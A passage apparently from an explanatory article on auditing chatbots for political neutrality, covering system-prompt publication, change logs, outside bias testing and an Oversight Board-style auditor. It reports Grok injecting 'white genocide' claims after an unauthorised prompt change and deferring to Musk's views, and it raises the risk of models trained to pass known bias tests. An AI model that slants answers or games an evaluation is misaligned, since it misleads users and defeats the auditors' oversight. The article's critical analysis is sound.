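They rate each technique for utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (the user's control over what they get). None passes on all five, though uniform neutrality fails only on user agency. The worked answers reduce that weakness by combining techniques: reasonable pluralism for the open question about rent control, following the user's choice for the essay, and uniform neutrality in treating mirror-image requests alike.

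The biggest disagreement is over loaded questions. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to refuse "bad faith" questions about conspiracy theories, such as how much longer the authorities can keep a secret. The loaded MMR question resembles these, but a frightened parent might ask it sincerely. Refusing to answer could confirm the parent's suspicion that someone is hiding something, while a correction gives them a reason to change their mind.

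Another proposal is to choose among techniques with a fixed decision tree, which is transparent but rigid, or by combining many people's preferences, which adapts better but may favour the majority. Neither is reliable for questions of fact. Someone must classify the MMR question as settled before a decision tree can be applied to it, and a vote among users is a poor way to make that classification.

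### What developers already publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude app. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publishing the prompt makes such changes easier to detect, provided the published text is the one the company uses. It wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training, such as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions.

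Change logs let outsiders match a change in a model's behaviour to a date. OpenAI's release notes include a January 2026 change to the instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, and an admission that the company had lowered another model's thinking time by mistake. OpenAI doesn't say in the notes whether either change affected political answers. Publishing a bias score from before and after each change would fill that gap.

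Developers also correct their published results, much as British broadcasters must correct significant mistakes in news. Eleven days after publishing its test, Anthropic corrected the reported share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, and noted the change at the bottom of the page.

Anyone can run Anthropic's paired-prompt test, and OpenAI has released a set of tests for its specification. But outsiders often test something different from what the public uses. Peters and colleagues accessed the three models they tested through a service for programmers and gave them a plain prompt. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts, although it had found that these can noticeably affect even-handedness. Even OpenAI's own bias test left out web search, which ChatGPT may use for questions about current politics. A proper outside audit would need test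 accounts in the real app, with search and memory switched on.

### Who would judge?

Detailed proposals for an independent body to judge AI neutrality are hard to find. Fisher and colleagues suggest a voluntary code of conduct like those in journalism, but doubt that self-regulation would be enough. They leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on their "political nutrition label". Anthropic hopes to work with other companies on a shared standard for measuring bias. Peters and colleagues, who released their own test, say that no standardised audit exists for AI models that inform voters.

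Meta's Oversight Board is a partial precedent. Since 2020 it has heard appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram and published its reasons. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump but objected that the company had made the suspension indefinite without a clear standard. Meta pays for the board through a trust, which lets the board rule against the company, though it still depends on Meta's money.

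A similar body for chatbots would need to judge patterns of answers, because a single answer reveals little. It could write its own paired questions and keep some of them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. People with different politics could check a sample of the automated grading, and the body could publish the answers along with its reasons. The largest developers could fund it jointly, and its members could serve fixed terms so that no single company or minister could remove them. It wouldn't need the power to fine anyone at first, since regular comparisons by someone other than the developers would already be an improvement.
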